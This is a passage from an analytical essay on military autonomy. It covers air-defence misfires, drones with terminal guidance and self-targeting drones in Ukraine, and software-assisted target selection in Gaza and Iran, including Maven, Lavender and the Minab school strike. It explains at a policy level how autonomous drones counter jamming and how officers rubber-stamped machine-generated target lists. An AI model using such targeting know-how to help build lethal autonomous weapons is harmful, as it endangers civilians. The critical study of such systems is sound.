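In a smaller case in February 2026, the US military used a laser near the Mexican border to bring down a drone belonging to the US border agency. In a joint statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the two agencies called the aircraft "seemingly threatening". Nobody was hurt, and the statement does not indicate how much of the decision a computer made.

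### Counting interceptions

Despite these mistakes, automated defences have succeeded many times. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, and Israel said that it and its allies had stopped 99 per cent of them. Fighter pilots shot down many of the drones, so automated batteries account for only part of that success. The *Gravely*'s last-ditch use of its Phalanx is a clearer example, because asking a person to approve the shot could easily have led to the loss of the ship.

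Government counts of interceptions are not always reliable. In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush said that the Patriot system had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scud missiles it had engaged. The following year, congressional auditors found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of engagements.

On 9 March 2026, an explosion injured 32 people in a residential neighbourhood in Bahrain. Bahrain and the United States blamed an Iranian drone. *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Bahrain took nearly two weeks to acknowledge that a Patriot missile was involved, and then described the event as a successful interception that had saved lives.

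Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, studied a video of the launch and pictures of the damage. They conclude with moderate-to-high confidence that an American-operated Patriot passed over the neighbourhood, and they believe its low-altitude explosion caused most of the harm. They found no drone debris, and neither government has produced evidence of a drone, although one could have been there without leaving recognisable remains. The government that keeps the tally therefore decides whether such an event counts as an interception or an accident. When Bahrain announced in November that it had intercepted several more Iranian attacks, it did report damage from falling shrapnel (Hindustan Times, *Iran says targeted 2 US Patriot radar systems in Bahrain*, 2026).

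Still, an interception leaves wreckage, video and usually a press release, while an avoided error leaves no evidence. If an officer holds fire on an odd-looking track that turns out to be an airliner, the passengers land without knowing that anyone considered shooting at them. Failing to fire at a real attack, by contrast, is very visible. After a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan in January 2024, Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, reported preliminary indications that the defenders had mistaken it for one of their own drones returning to base.

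The public record is biased towards firing quickly because it includes the attacks that fast defences stopped and those that got through when operators hesitated, but hardly any of the cases in which hesitation saved lives. Armed forces could correct some of this bias by reviewing their recordings and counting how often operators correctly refused a computer's recommendation, but they would have little reason to publish the results.

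### How supervision became normal

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two scholars of international relations, think that these weapons have most affected what people accept as human control. They examined 28 air-defence systems and the best-known failures. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode (2021) summarises their argument that decades of developing, testing and using such systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control in particular situations, and that this sets a bad precedent for other weapons.

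Navies and armies bought faster defences, wrote procedures for them and trained crews to follow the procedures. A person at a console with a button and a few seconds to supervise came to count as control, without any government having to announce that this was enough. Bode and Watts argue that this control is meaningful only if the operator understands how the system picks targets and where it goes wrong, knows enough about the situation outside, and has the capacity to question the system's recommendations. The crew that shot down the Tornado had little of this understanding, knowledge or capacity. The *Vincennes* crew had a system that tracked the airliner correctly, but they misread what it showed them in the stress of a gun battle.

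Another case is the Ukrainian airliner that Iran shot down near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. Iran said that the crew of a mobile missile launcher had moved it without realigning its radar, could not reach their headquarters, and fired anyway. An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide. By Iran's account, no automatic mode caused the launch, but the operator had to rely on a machine's reading that he had no time to check.

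Bode and Watts are convincing about the precedent, since advocates of new autonomous weapons do cite Phalanx to show that the principle is old. Their claim that human control has "diminished" is harder to accept without asking what control was like before. In July 1943 Allied gunners off Sicily, whose guns had no automatic mode, shot down 23 of the 144 transport aircraft carrying American paratroops over the Allied fleet. The gunners were firing by eye at night, just after an air raid, and did not exercise much meaningful control either.

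Defenders of these systems answer that the weapons protect small, known areas and fire at objects, not people. Differences between versions of the same gun give this some support. SIPRI notes that the land-based Phalanx can engage only incoming projectiles, while the ship-based version can also fire at fast boats, and it attributes the difference mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong target on land.

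Similar caution long held back active protection systems, which fire automatically at rockets aimed at a tank and must react even faster than a ship's gun. Despite this need for speed, the United States, which pioneered the technology, had not fielded one by 2017. SIPRI mentions concerns about the systems' extremely short reaction time and the danger to civilians and friendly troops nearby. The US Army has since fitted an Israeli model to some of its tanks.

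Phalanx's accidents are reasonably consistent with the reply. In 1991 a US frigate's Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired at decoy material released by the battleship *Missouri* and hit the battleship with four rounds. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, and both crew members ejected. Neither accident killed anyone, and the gun's short range limits how many bystanders it can hit.

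The reply works much less well for Aegis and Patriot, whose missiles can reach aircraft tens of kilometres away. An area that size is seldom empty, and its contents change by the minute. Firing only at objects can still kill the people inside them, and the Tornado had two people in it. A target profile describes what the designers want to hit, but the people who died in these incidents were in aircraft that a computer or a crew had misclassified.

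Some proposals would enlarge the area in which machines decide. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *47 Seconds From Hell* describes a draft report by Clark and Gunzinger, of a Washington think tank, on defending ships against very large salvos. They propose using autonomous systems to shoot down most incoming missiles between 10 and 40 nautical miles away, and acknowledge that this would "turn over decision making to machines". Speed would force that choice only because the navy had first decided to stop relying on interceptors that hit missiles further out, where a crew still has time for a second shot. A defended area with a radius of 40 nautical miles (about 74 km) would cover some 17,000 square kilometres of sea, and in the Gulf many airliners would cross it every day.

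## Evidence from the war in Ukraine

A ship's crew may let a gun fire automatically because an incoming missile leaves them only seconds to react. Most drones in Ukraine are slow enough for a pilot to watch the whole attack on a screen, yet both armies have let software carry out more and more of it. They also use enormous numbers of drones, jam each other's radio links and target each other's pilots. The war therefore makes it easier to compare four possible reasons for autonomy: the speed of attacks, the number of drones, jamming and the danger to pilots.

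### Millions of missions

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. Other estimates exceed 95 per cent. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in what is measured, since drones' share of missions, targets hit and casualties can differ. CSIS also reports that Ukraine has about 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

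Ukraine's official figures come from Delta, the software its forces use to share a picture of the battlefield and record results. According to UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026), drone crews reported over 3 million strike missions, nearly 3.6 million reconnaissance missions and nearly 500,000 attempts to intercept aerial targets between March and the end of September 2026. The strike missions average about 14,000 a day. In July, Delta recorded more than 6,600 targets hit per day, so perhaps half of the strike missions hit a new target, or fewer if artillery accounts for some of the hits.

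The total number of mission records rose from about 196,000 a month at the start of the year to more than 1.8 million in September. Much of the rise must come from more units filing reports, because the armed forces were still introducing the recording system.

Censor.NET's *Almost 24 thousand enemy drones-copters were destroyed by Defense Forces in August* (2026) reports that units record each result on video and a fund under the digital ministry verifies it. This is a better check than armies usually have on their own claims, but the ministry is still counting its own side's successes, and the programme rewards units with points for confirmed hits. Relying on video also favours drones, because they carry cameras to their targets, unlike artillery shells.

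Production figures are vaguer. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that drone deliveries to the army rose almost 3.7 times compared with the same period of 2025, and orders rose 5.5 times. These ratios don't show whether the army has more drones than crews to fly them.

### Three to six people for one drone

According to CSIS, it typically takes three to six people to hit one target with one FPV drone, a small attack drone whose pilot sees through its camera. Each drone has a pilot, someone else watches the sensors and the jamming, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack.

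If each crew flies ten strike missions a day, 14,000 missions a day require 1,400 crews of three to six people, or between 4,200 and 8,400 people in total. The real number must be higher, because crews need rest and replacements, and the army has to keep some crews on quiet parts of the front. Ukraine can find that many people, but it has to train them, and it is also short of soldiers for other jobs.

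CSIS calls software "the only way out" of this problem. That may be right for most of the work, but the decision to fire is a small part of it. Suppose five drones each have a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander, or 20 people in total. If software lets one pilot fly all five, 16 people are enough. If the drones also share a commander and a sensor operator, eight are enough, and a person still approves every attack. Letting the drones attack without approval would save at most one more person.

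Some Ukrainian units are already moving in this direction. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a National Guard unit that flies heavy bomber drones, has put five of them under a single pilot to save manpower. The fan-out formula implies that each bomber must then fly unattended for four times as long as the pilot needs to deal with it. That is plausible for a bomber flying to a known position, and the pilot could usually still approve each bomb release.

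This is good evidence that a shortage of people pushes armies to automate flying. It would be evidence that the shortage pushes them towards autonomous weapons only if pilots with five drones began letting the drones choose their own targets.

### The last few hundred metres

A radio-controlled drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands. Jammers are often placed near what they protect, so the interference gets stronger as the drone approaches, while the pilot's signal gets weaker. A drone that dives behind trees or buildings can lose the link even without jamming. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose control just before the hit, when a small steering error matters most.

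Terminal guidance lets a drone continue its attack if jamming cuts the link to its operator. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes how it works on the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood. The operator finds a target on the video and locks on to it. The drone's computer then tracks that patch of the image by its contrast and movement, and corrects the drone's course to follow it. The software can't distinguish a tank from a tractor, so the operator's choice of target is the only check on what the drone hits.

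Bondar writes that every mass-produced version of the Molniya now has simple terminal guidance software, and that Russia launched about 2,200 of the twin-engine model in September 2025. Such software is therefore common on the Russian side.

Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports a claim by Ukraine's defence ministry and its technology accelerator, Brave1, that AI-guided strikes increased tenfold in 2026. The claim is hard to interpret without a starting number. The number of recorded missions of all kinds rose about ninefold in the same months, as more units adopted the reporting system. If the ministry counted AI-guided strikes from those records, wider reporting could explain most of the increase. Terminal guidance has clearly become common, but the claim is weak evidence of how fast it spread.

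The ministry has also tested such drones in large trials. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, about as long as the captain of the *Carney* had for a whole engagement. But the drone's pilot can usually circle and look again before starting the attack, so the short time before impact is a poor reason to take the choice of target away from the pilot.

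According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the ministry says that a human decides whether to use the technology. This is a weak assurance, because deciding to use the technology does not always mean choosing the target. A pilot who picks out a vehicle before switching on the guidance has chosen the target, but one who switches it on and lets the software find a vehicle has chosen much less.

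The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module from $150 and claims that it makes hits two to five times as frequent while adding 10 to 20 per cent to a drone's cost. A fivefold improvement is possible only where no more than one drone in five would otherwise hit, so the company's highest figure can apply only in bad conditions such as heavy jamming. Even doubling the hit rate for 20 per cent more money would cut the cost of each hit by 40 per cent and halve the number of flights per hit. An army that buys terminal guidance because of jamming therefore also eases its shortage of pilots.

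Some manufacturers' claims about their drones are poorly supported. The Russian company ZALA Aero publicised a strike by its Lancet drone on a fast Ukrainian naval drone as a sign of better guidance. Ukrainian specialists who watched the video told CSIS that the Lancet moved more like a drone steered by a person all the way to the target. Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that it had ever fielded one.

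### Drones on a cable

Armies also counter jamming by replacing the radio link with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it that carries the video and commands. Jammers can't affect the fibre, so the pilot keeps control until impact. Russia was the first to use such drones on a large scale. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

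The National Guard's use of cables for most of its drones helps to separate the explanations for why forces want autonomy. Cables would be of little use to a force that mainly wanted to use fewer pilots, because each cable drone needs a pilot for its whole flight, and they would not help a force that mainly wanted to attack faster. But if the main problem is jamming, a cable is a good substitute for autonomous software. The National Guard seems willing to keep a person in control when it can keep its link to the drone.

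The comparison has limits. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, and it includes Lasar's Group, which uses one pilot for five bombers. The Guard has therefore chosen a labour-intensive method for many of its drones and a labour-saving one for others. Some units may also fit guidance software to cable drones, which would suggest that they value the software for its accuracy as well.

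Bondar notes that cables add weight, which reduces how much explosive a drone can carry and how long it can fly. Cables also limit how far a drone can fly. If jamming is the main reason for autonomy, software should control more of the attack in drones that fly too far for a cable. The twin-engine Molniya, which has a range of up to 80 km, fits this pattern, and so does the V2U, the Russian drone that comes closest to choosing its own targets.

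### Interceptor drones

Interceptor drones are the strongest evidence from Ukraine for the argument that faster attacks and growing numbers of armed robots push armed forces towards autonomous weapons. In October 2025, CSIS counted about 5,300 Shahed-type drones, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. Expensive missiles are poorly suited to stopping so many cheap drones. In late September 2026, the spokesman of Ukraine's air force said that ground-based defences were working "if there are missiles", according to UNN's *Russia sharply increased attacks using jet-powered drones in September* (2026). He asked manufacturers for defences they could produce in large numbers.

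The attacks have also become faster. UA.News' *Jet-powered drones traveling at 400 km/h* (2026) lists 2,722 ordinary Shaheds and 1,935 jet-powered ones among the aircraft that Ukraine shot down in September. Jet-powered drones made up about two fifths of these Shaheds, though the figures leave out the drones that got through.

Suppose that defenders detect a drone 20 km from its target and an interceptor needs two minutes to reach it. An ordinary Shahed flying at 180 km/h takes 400 seconds to arrive, which leaves more than four and a half minutes to decide. A jet-powered drone flying at 400 km/h takes 180 seconds, which leaves one minute. In this illustrative example, the faster drone leaves much less time for a human decision but does not make one impossible.

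Steering is a harder problem. If an interceptor and a jet fly at each other at 400 km/h each, the distance between them shrinks by 222 metres per second. If the video is delayed by a tenth of a second, the jet is 22 metres closer than it looks, which is several times the jet's length. A pilot can reduce the problem by approaching from behind, but the interceptor must then be faster than the jet. Speed is therefore a strong reason to let software steer the last part of the interception, but a much weaker reason to let it choose what to intercept.

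Large numbers of targets make it harder for people to approve each interception, but the task remains manageable. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, is building a battery of 64 interceptors that needs people only for the last step. If 64 targets arrived within five minutes and each decision took 15 seconds, four people could approve every interception. Without automation, the battery might need 64 pilots. Nearly all the savings in staff therefore come from automating the flying, and automating the last step as well would add little.

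For now, Ukrainian rules require a person to confirm an attack even when the target is a Shahed drone, according to 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*. When journalists asked Kokhanovskyy whether he would like his interceptors to work without confirmation, he said he would like that very much.

The same rule should apply to the Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor that Britain has also agreed to produce. Its operator would then be in the loop, however much of the flight the software handles. But this would be a rule for crews rather than a technical limit, so if the software can recognise a Shahed and complete the interception, removing the confirmation might take only a change to the settings or code.

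Ukraine has a better case than most countries would for letting interceptors attack Shahed drones without human approval. No airliners fly over Ukraine during the war, and a Shahed has nobody on board. An interceptor could still hit a friendly aircraft by mistake, because Ukraine also sends F-16s and other crewed aircraft against the drones. The US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a friendly jet in similar circumstances, although small interceptors that compare an object's shape with a profile might be less likely to confuse a fighter with a Shahed.

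### Russia's V2U

The V2U carries a warhead of up to three kilograms and can fly 40 to 60 km. Bondar concludes from Ukrainian technical analyses that it is "likely" a fully autonomous weapon. Her most useful evidence is that the V2Us Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, through which an operator could reach them, but those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of communication.

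Each drone also carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that can run image-recognition software. Ukrainian analysts reportedly found such software on it, trained to recognise objects such as vehicles. Without a link to an operator, the drone has no control signal for the enemy to jam, and nobody can call it back. If it chooses a target after launch, it does so without human control.

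Accounts of how V2Us behave in the air are less convincing. In May 2025 a group of seven reportedly left their planned route after finding a crowd of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. Bondar treats this as an attack the drones chose without an operator. But Ukraine was still recovering V2Us with modems in June and July, so an operator could have seen the vehicles and ordered the attack. She is more cautious about the wing markings, which might let the drones recognise one another without radio, and says this cannot be confirmed.

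Bondar also co-wrote CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia's V2U comes closest. The paper later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These statements are consistent only if "end-to-end" autonomy is a stricter standard than full autonomy. CSIS uses the term for a drone that receives a goal, plans its own route, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. A V2U that flies a route its operator planned and attacks the first lorry it recognises would not meet that standard, but it would still be an autonomous weapon by the usual definition.

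### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

In June 2026 *New Scientist* reported a Ukrainian test that may have been the first time autonomous drones killed people. Its source was Kokhanovskyy, speaking at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. In his account, summarised in Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes to a stretch of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to attack anything their software recognised in that area. Operators had no video and no way to intervene.

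The unit then sent piloted drones to check the result, and they found what Kokhanovskyy called a couple of soldiers and one truck. If the attack destroyed all of these, ten quadcopters hit about three targets. Piloted drones might have done as well or better, but nobody has published a comparison.

The evidence for the attack is thin, and 24 Kanal notes that nobody has released footage or other direct proof. Glavnoe.in.ua's *Без оператора і без зв’язку* adds that Kokhanovskyy was not there and attributes the test to a Ukrainian unit. Artillery or a piloted drone could easily have killed the soldiers near Bakhmut before the second group of drones arrived. The date is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) places the test in 2024, but Kokhanovskyy linked it to a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and Ukraine's main counteroffensive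 around Bakhmut was in 2023.

Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. His company makes drones, and he said officials were discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the rule requiring human confirmation. A story about drones that leave "everything" dead helps to sell the technology. But the story is a little more credible because it could also embarrass a government that says it keeps people in control.

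He said Ukraine did not use the system more widely because the defence ministry prohibited full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. An officer from a Ukrainian drone regiment that had no part in the test told *New Scientist* that his unit uses no drones that choose their own targets. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) relays Ars Technica's point that drones that attack anything in an area could hit civilians or friendly troops, so an army would have to plan each launch very carefully.

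Ukraine has nevertheless tested autonomous weapons again. Censor.NET's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, described recent tests in occupied Crimea of a system that selects its own targets. He said that it had attacked fuel stores and military equipment and that no civilians had died. Ukraine can't easily check these claims in territory that Russia controls, though they may be true. The tests suggest that by 2026 the ministry's prohibition had exceptions, at least far from Ukrainian troops.

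### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. The explosion killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that nobody was piloting the drone. They think Russian operators programmed it to fly to the petrol station, where its software was to pick out the exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

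The drone was a Molniya, a type that normally has only terminal guidance. The claim that this one was autonomous therefore depends on what investigators found in the wreckage and who could check those findings.

| Finding | Who reported or checked it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had no antennas, and their group sent no radio signals | Ukrainian air-defence officers and investigators | A drone that flies to preset coordinates needs no link either |
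| Two drones from Russian attacks on the city contained Nvidia computers | New York Times reporters photographed them, and Nvidia identified the model | The same computer can run navigation or terminal guidance |
| A computer from the attack held images of the terrain | Ukrainian specialists | The images show how the drone found its way, not how it chose a target |
| Its code showed which types of object the drone could recognise and attack | Ukrainian specialists | Outside experts have not publicly confirmed this reading |

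Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* states the point about antennas explicitly. The Nvidia computer is not conclusive by itself either. According to UNITED24 Media, Ukrainian intelligence found one in an upgraded Shahed and believes it may provide target recognition and terminal guidance. The code is therefore the important evidence, but the people who described it work for or with one side in the war.

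Another gap, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), is that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode. Bondar told the Times that this would be the first documented case of a self-targeting Russian drone killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita presents her judgement as conditional on the findings being right.

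The crash doesn't show whether the drone's software chose a target, because a drone that had recognised a propane tank and one following a preset route could both have hit the same wall. The software may not have chosen any target before the crash, in which case bad flying caused the deaths.

How much choice the operators gave up is also debatable. If they selected the petrol station and the software selected a tank within it, they had chosen what to attack and left only the aim point to the software. The drone would then be more like a missile that aims for the weakest part of a ship than like the quadcopters near Bakhmut, which were to attack anything in an area. Hindustan Times instead describes the operators as sending the drone to an area without designating a target. In that case, the drone would be an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, because the operators chose a category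 of object and left the software to find one. The code could show which version is right if it revealed what the drone would have done had it found no tank at the petrol station.

Whichever is right, jamming explains the design much better than the need for speed does. A petrol station doesn't move, and the operators had all the time they wanted to choose one. Both armies also interfere with the satellite navigation that can guide a drone to fixed coordinates, but a camera that recognises landmarks and tanks doesn't need it. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing such drones against the city since May, so some of these attacks may have been mainly tests of the software.

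### Jamming, then manpower

The evidence from Ukraine suggests that jamming is the main reason for letting software handle more of the attack. The strongest evidence comes from changes to the drones themselves. Russia removed the modem from its V2U drone, and Ukraine's National Guard switched most of its drones to cable control. Jamming would explain both changes, even though the first removes human control and the second preserves it. A need for faster decisions would explain neither, and a shortage of pilots would explain only the first.

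Wartime publicity distorts this evidence less than it distorts claims about whether a person or software chose a target, because a cable or a missing modem is difficult to exaggerate and hundreds of crews handle such drones. Ukrainian officials gain from presenting Russian drones as killer robots, which may persuade other governments to restrict the sale of computers and send more air defences. They also gain from saying that their own drones remain under human control. Manufacturers on both sides gain from exaggerating what their software can do.

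Russia's training programmes are further evidence that growing numbers of drones are not its main reason for adopting autonomous weapons. Bondar describes volunteer schools that have trained thousands of servicemen and other students, a new branch for unmanned systems and drone lessons for schoolchildren. Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, for civilian as well as military work. It has thus met a shortage of operators by training more of them, and it removed the V2U's link while that training was expanding. The V2U may still reduce the need for pilots somewhat, but despair of finding enough of them doesn't seem to be why Russia built it.

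In Ukraine, manpower matters more. Lasar's Group gave it as the reason for its five-bomber arrangement, and the army can buy drones more easily than it can recruit people. So far, this has mostly led to the automation of flying. The wish to save lives also encourages automation, because drone pilots have become prime targets. Pilots are safer if they can work from further away, and they can still choose the target unless the link to the drone fails.

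Speed is the reason for autonomy with the least support outside air defence. In air defence, it is a good reason to let an interceptor steer itself into a jet-powered Shahed. If these drones become faster or arrive in larger groups, speed could also become a reason to stop requiring human confirmation.

Hindustan Times points out that a drone with terminal guidance and a drone that chooses its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in their software. An army that has fitted terminal guidance to most of its drones because of jamming will already own much of the hardware for autonomous weapons. If it later runs short of pilots, it could update the software to let those drones choose their own targets.

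## Faster target selection by software in Gaza and Iran

In Ukraine, software mostly helps with the last seconds of an attack, after a pilot has chosen the target. Israel and the United States have used software at the start of the kill chain, to help choose targets. A person still approves each strike, but some critics want the law to treat these decision-support systems as weapons. The systems speed up planning, but if a staff proposes ten times as many targets a day, the people who approve strikes have a tenth of the time for each one, unless the force adds reviewers.

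### What Maven does between detection and strike

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir makes for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how people use it.

| Step | What the software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Searches satellite images and drone video and draws a box around possible targets | Confirm or correct the labels |
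| Identifying | Puts images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on one map | Judge what the object is and whether they may attack it |
| Deciding | Ranks the available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Choose the target and the weapon, and approve the strike |
| Striking | Transmits the order | Fly the aircraft or launch the missile |
| Checking | Displays new images of the target | Judge the result |

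Software saves most time in collecting data, before anyone judges a target. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the collecting, an analyst could spend about 33 times as long on each target, or process about 33 times as many targets with no more thought about each. Cukor's percentages sound more like an impression than a measurement, but any large saving gives commanders the same choice.

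In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that was famous for its efficiency. The corps needed about 20 people, and the earlier staff had more than 2,000. The exercises are weak evidence for CSIS's conclusion that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, because a staff can match another's output while checking less, and an exercise puts no civilians at risk. Staff also need to check how Maven labels objects. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites Pentagon data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time.

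### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used software called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects whom the army could kill (Abraham 2024, *‘Lavender’*). His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, whom +972 Magazine (2024) identified only by initials.

According to Abraham, early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why it had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer described people's role as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was a man. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) repeats the article's figure of a 10 per cent error rate.

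If that rate is right, a list of 1,000 names would include about 100 people whom Lavender had marked by mistake. Checking that each target is male would catch very few of these mistakes, because most of the 100 would presumably be men whom the software had wrongly linked to an armed group. The officers were in the loop, but they weren't checking that link, which was the most likely error. Participants in the experiments on automation bias often had no way to check a machine's advice, but these officers apparently had the raw intelligence and weren't required to read it.

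The Conversation describes two related systems that +972 reported on. Habsora proposes buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy? alerts the military when a person Lavender has marked returns home, often to their family. If Lavender has marked the wrong person, an attack at that moment can kill a whole household by mistake.

The Israeli military confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said that the software is only used for advice and that people make the decisions. In a statement that the Guardian published, it also denied using AI to identify militants. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

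Both sides therefore agree that officers consulted such software, but they disagree about how carefully officers checked the results. The 20-second figure is one unnamed officer's description of their own practice, and the 10 per cent figure also comes from the magazine's unnamed sources. Neither the military nor an outside inquiry appears to have confirmed either figure. The military's statement doesn't refute the 20-second figure, because a rule that analysts must examine every target doesn't show how long they spent on each one.

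### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to CSIS, that was ten times as many as was possible before Maven. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that Maven, with the help of Anthropic's Claude model, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. According to DefenseScoop, he added that AI could turn hours or days of work "into seconds".

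The first day's total is a poor measure of how fast Maven finds targets. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the operation the "culmination of months", according to The Washington Times (2026), so planners had probably prepared much of the list in advance. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* suggests that they added targets more slowly once the first list ran out, because somebody has to identify and validate each new one. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, or about 340 a day, a third of the opening rate.

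Israel's attack on Hezbollah in Lebanon in September 2024 followed a similar pattern. Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in air campaigns, writes that Israel announced it had struck 1,600 targets in the first 24 hours, after which the number dropped to 280.

According to Rudaw, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claimed that 50 to 100 analysts took six months to target 1,000 sites in Iraq in 2003, while one person did the equivalent for Iran in two weeks. With 40-hour weeks, the working time per target would have fallen from between 52 and 104 hours to less than five minutes. Sankar has a commercial interest in the claim. The comparison also probably leaves out people who gathered intelligence on the Iranian sites in earlier years, since a planner can add a target in five minutes only by relying on what is already in the database.

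### Minutes per target

The average time available for each target depends on how many people review targets and how long they work:

minutes per target = reviewers × hours each × 60 ÷ targets

Airwars bases its Gaza figures on Israel's announcement that it had struck 11,000 targets in 23 days, or about 478 a day. The table assumes each reviewer works 12 hours a day.

| Campaign | Targets per day | 5 reviewers | 20 reviewers | 100 reviewers |
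|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel in Gaza, first weeks | 478 | 8 min | 30 min | 2.5 hours |
| United States in Iran, first day | 1,000 | 4 min | 14 min | 1.2 hours |
| United States in Iran, 38-day average | 342 | 11 min | 42 min | 3.5 hours |

Only the numbers of targets are public, and they come from the governments that did the bombing. The numbers of reviewers and hours are assumptions, and the figure of 20 reviewers comes from the army exercises. Reviewers also have to examine targets they reject, which leaves less time for each, and if three people must check each target in turn, each person has a third of the time shown. Reviewers who start before the war have much longer. If 20 people had reviewed the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran over the 30 days before the war, they would have had more than seven hours for each.

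At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 478 targets in less than three hours, which makes it harder to blame the short checks in Gaza on the number of strikes. Lavender's lists were longer than the list of targets struck, and they named people, whereas the army's total probably included many buildings. Even so, 50 officers could have spent half an hour on each of 30,000 names in 25 days. The army may not have had 50 qualified officers to spare. If it did, the checks were short because of a decision about how much checking was worth doing.

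A force that falls behind in reviewing targets can add reviewers or strike fewer targets that day, so faster planning gives it little reason to remove the person who approves strikes. The more immediate danger is that faster planning leaves that person almost no time to check each target.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base, on land that had once been part of it. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. According to the Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Pentagon officials planned to delay their inquiry's report until after the congressional elections at the earliest.

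What is known of the inquiry comes from unnamed officials who took part in it and spoke to Bloomberg. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries their account, describes a series of smaller failures:

- The main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to that database.
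- The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, which left less time to finalise targets. With Maven, staff did in several minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take hours.
- Some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this.
- Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and CENTCOM's team from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, although such reviews had become routine.

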